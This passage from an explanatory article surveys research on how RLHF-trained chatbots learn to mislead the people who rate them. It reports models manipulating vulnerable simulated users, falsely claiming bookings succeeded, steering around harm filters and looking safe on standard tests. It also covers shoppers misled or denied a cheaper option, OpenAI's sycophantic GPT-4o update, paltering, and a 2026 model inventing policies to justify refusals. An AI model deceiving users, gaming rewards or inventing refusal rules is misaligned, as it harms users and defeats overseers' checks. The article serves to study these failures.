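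These experiments can't show how common vulnerable users are, because the researchers chose the 2% figure and wrote the vulnerability into the simulator's instructions. The researchers assumed that some people reliably reward advice that hurts them, and that these people reveal this in their profile or messages. Nobody checked the simulated ratings against those of real people in such situations. The researchers acknowledge that some of the settings are also unrealistic. The simulated booking service failed every time, and in the experiment on risky choices, users who took the risk always had a good experience. Williams and colleagues wanted to show that manipulation can emerge in plausible situations, not to estimate how often it does.

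### How well the safeguards worked

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety examples into the training. These did little to reduce the harmful behavior, even when they made up 75% of the data. But they improved the models' scores on standard tests of toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), so a developer who relied on those tests would have thought the problem was shrinking.

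The tests often missed the problem even without the added safety data. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained therapy model scored the same as the original model. Standard tests contain few of the cues the model uses to recognize a vulnerable user, so they seldom trigger the harmful behavior.

The second safeguard was a filter that used GPT-4o-mini to remove conversations it classified as harmful before the model trained on them. The researchers tried four versions, including one that gave the filter a list of principles and another that used the rejected conversations as negative examples. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was best in every setting.

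In the booking task, the filter stopped the assistant from falsely claiming success. The assistant then learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Users still didn't find out about the error, and the new behavior was harder for the filter to recognize.

The filter worked much better at spotting overt encouragement in the therapy and political conversations. But the models could still learn harmful behavior from the borderline conversations it let through, since removing the worst examples doesn't remove the incentive if the remaining ones still favor the same behavior.

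### Rating the advice after its outcome

Another approach is to give people better information before they rate. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) do this with simulated hindsight in *RLHS*. In their main setting, a shopper needs a product with a certain feature, and only the chatbot knows which of three products have it. In ordinary RLHF, the shopper rates the chatbot at the end of the conversation. In RLHS, the shopper rates it after deciding what to buy and seeing a language model's simulation of what happens next, such as finding that the new television lacks the required resolution.

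The difference is in whose beliefs determine the expected benefit U:

rating at once ≈ E[U], given what the shopper believes after the conversation

rating in hindsight ≈ E[U], given what the simulation predicts after the purchase

A chatbot can raise the immediate rating by making the shopper too optimistic, but this can't improve the simulated outcome, because what the product is like in the simulation doesn't depend on the conversation.

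Liang and colleagues scored a purchase as −1 if the product lacked the required feature. Otherwise, the score was the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price the shopper paid. Buying nothing scored 0. If the suitable televisions cost $1,438 and $1,860, buying the cheaper one scores 1 and buying the other scores 1,438/1,860 = 0.77.

All the training used simulated shoppers. A version of Llama 2 trained on immediate ratings reached an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its shoppers' purchases scored −0.71. Training on hindsight ratings instead lowered the average rating to 0.41 but raised the purchase score to 0.18.

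The researchers then had 200 people each shop with one of two trained versions of Llama 3 8B. Each person rated the chatbot twice, before and after learning whether the purchase met the requirement. Buyers could then keep or return the product, and the researchers used these choices to calculate the regret rate.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
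| Rating after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Purchase score (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots almost equally before they knew the outcome, but every later measure strongly favored the one trained with hindsight. The study used only ten shopping scenarios, the chatbots' replies were written in advance, and nobody was spending their own money, so the size of the benefit in a real shop is uncertain. It also had no untrained chatbot for comparison, so the claim that training on immediate ratings makes shoppers worse off than before the training depends on the simulations, in which purchase scores fell steadily as training continued.

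In a separate check, the simulated shopper chose between two shops' chatbots in ten scenarios, and its choice matched that of the majority of 30 people every time. It also matched 95% of people's purchasing decisions. Ten scenarios are too few to establish how often they agree, since a true agreement rate of 70% could produce the same result. Still, the simulated shopper seems to have been a good model of what shoppers think before they know the outcome. Making it more accurate would have done little to protect real shoppers, because they were also misled.

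The simulated outcome is itself a proxy and can leave out things that matter. Liang and colleagues describe a shopper who needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two dishwashers had them, at $950 and $770. The chatbot trained with hindsight mentioned only the expensive one, and the shopper bought it. The simulated outcome included the fact that the racks were adjustable, but not that a cheaper dishwasher would have done, so the training didn't penalize the chatbot for withholding this.

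A simulation can also be wrong about what it does include. In the shopping task, the simulator only has to check whether a product has a feature, but the results of medical or career advice may take years to appear and depend on many facts the simulator doesn't have. The chatbot can't raise the forecast through persuasion, but it can raise it by steering people towards decisions whose results the simulator overestimates. Some inaccuracy was tolerable in the shopping task, where the purchase score fell only from 0.18 to 0.12 when Llama 2 simulated the outcomes itself in place of a model ten times larger.

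### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

ChatGPT, a product with hundreds of millions of users, has had a similar problem. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company changed the model's instructions late on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

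The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also says that user feedback can favor agreeable replies. Its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, similarly attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback.

This explanation is plausible, but it is the company's early assessment of its own mistake. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and neither account describes an experiment that separates these causes. The thumbs data probably contributed, but how much is unknown.

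OpenAI had tested the update on people, but this didn't prevent the failure. A small group of users tried it before the general release, and their ratings and usage suggested that they liked it. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because users had reacted favorably, and later called this the wrong decision. The trial measured much the same thing as the new reward, so it couldn't show that people were approving of replies that weren't good for them. The chatbot that led shoppers to the wrong televisions would also have passed a trial based on immediate ratings.

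OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy, let concerns about a model's behavior block a release even when user trials look good, and give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. Users' satisfaction after a few months could reflect real consequences of the model's advice that a simulated outcome would miss. But this feedback is slow to collect, and users who never discover that the advice was wrong may remain satisfied.

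### Choosing a remedy

A developer can improve an inaccurate model of a person with fresh human judgments, records of real behavior or an ensemble of models. These methods helped with some of the learned listeners and simulated users. But when the model accurately predicts a person's mistaken judgments, the same methods may only make those predictions more precise. The developer then has to help the person judge better or use a reward that doesn't depend on the person's judgment.

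Developers could reward Wen and colleagues' programs for passing all the benchmark's tests, as the comparison run did. The question-answering task needs two changes. Giving the reward model the passage would make it more like the evaluators, and giving the evaluators more time would make them harder to fool. Extra time is less likely to help with a user who wants a therapist to approve of gambling, because that user isn't making a factual error that careful reading would expose. A developer may have to exclude such ratings from the reward, though the filtering experiments suggest this is hard to do reliably.

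### Whether newer models still mislead evaluators

Studies from 2025 and 2026 have mixed results. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of replies with a top satisfaction rating to more than 80%. In shopping conversations, it also increased all four kinds of misleading language that the study measured: empty rhetoric, vague qualifications, unsupported claims, and paltering, which means using true statements to give a false impression. The study found increases on other sets of questions too. This fits the results for shoppers in Liang and colleagues' study, though more misleading language doesn't by itself show that more people came to believe something false.

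Chandna and colleagues' results are more encouraging. With the full passage available, training on general preferences made a newer model considerably more accurate. Approval and correctness can evidently improve together when the model has enough information to answer correctly and the reward model has enough to check the answer. But newer models can also exploit a capable proxy. The model that Liu and colleagues trained in 2026 did this by inventing policies to justify its refusals.

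None of these studies trained one of today's leading models on predicted approval and then had people check its answers under a time limit. Better models make fewer mistakes, which should reduce the number of wrong answers that people accept. But their remaining mistakes are likely to be in harder problems, where a ten-minute check with a few simple tests reveals even less.
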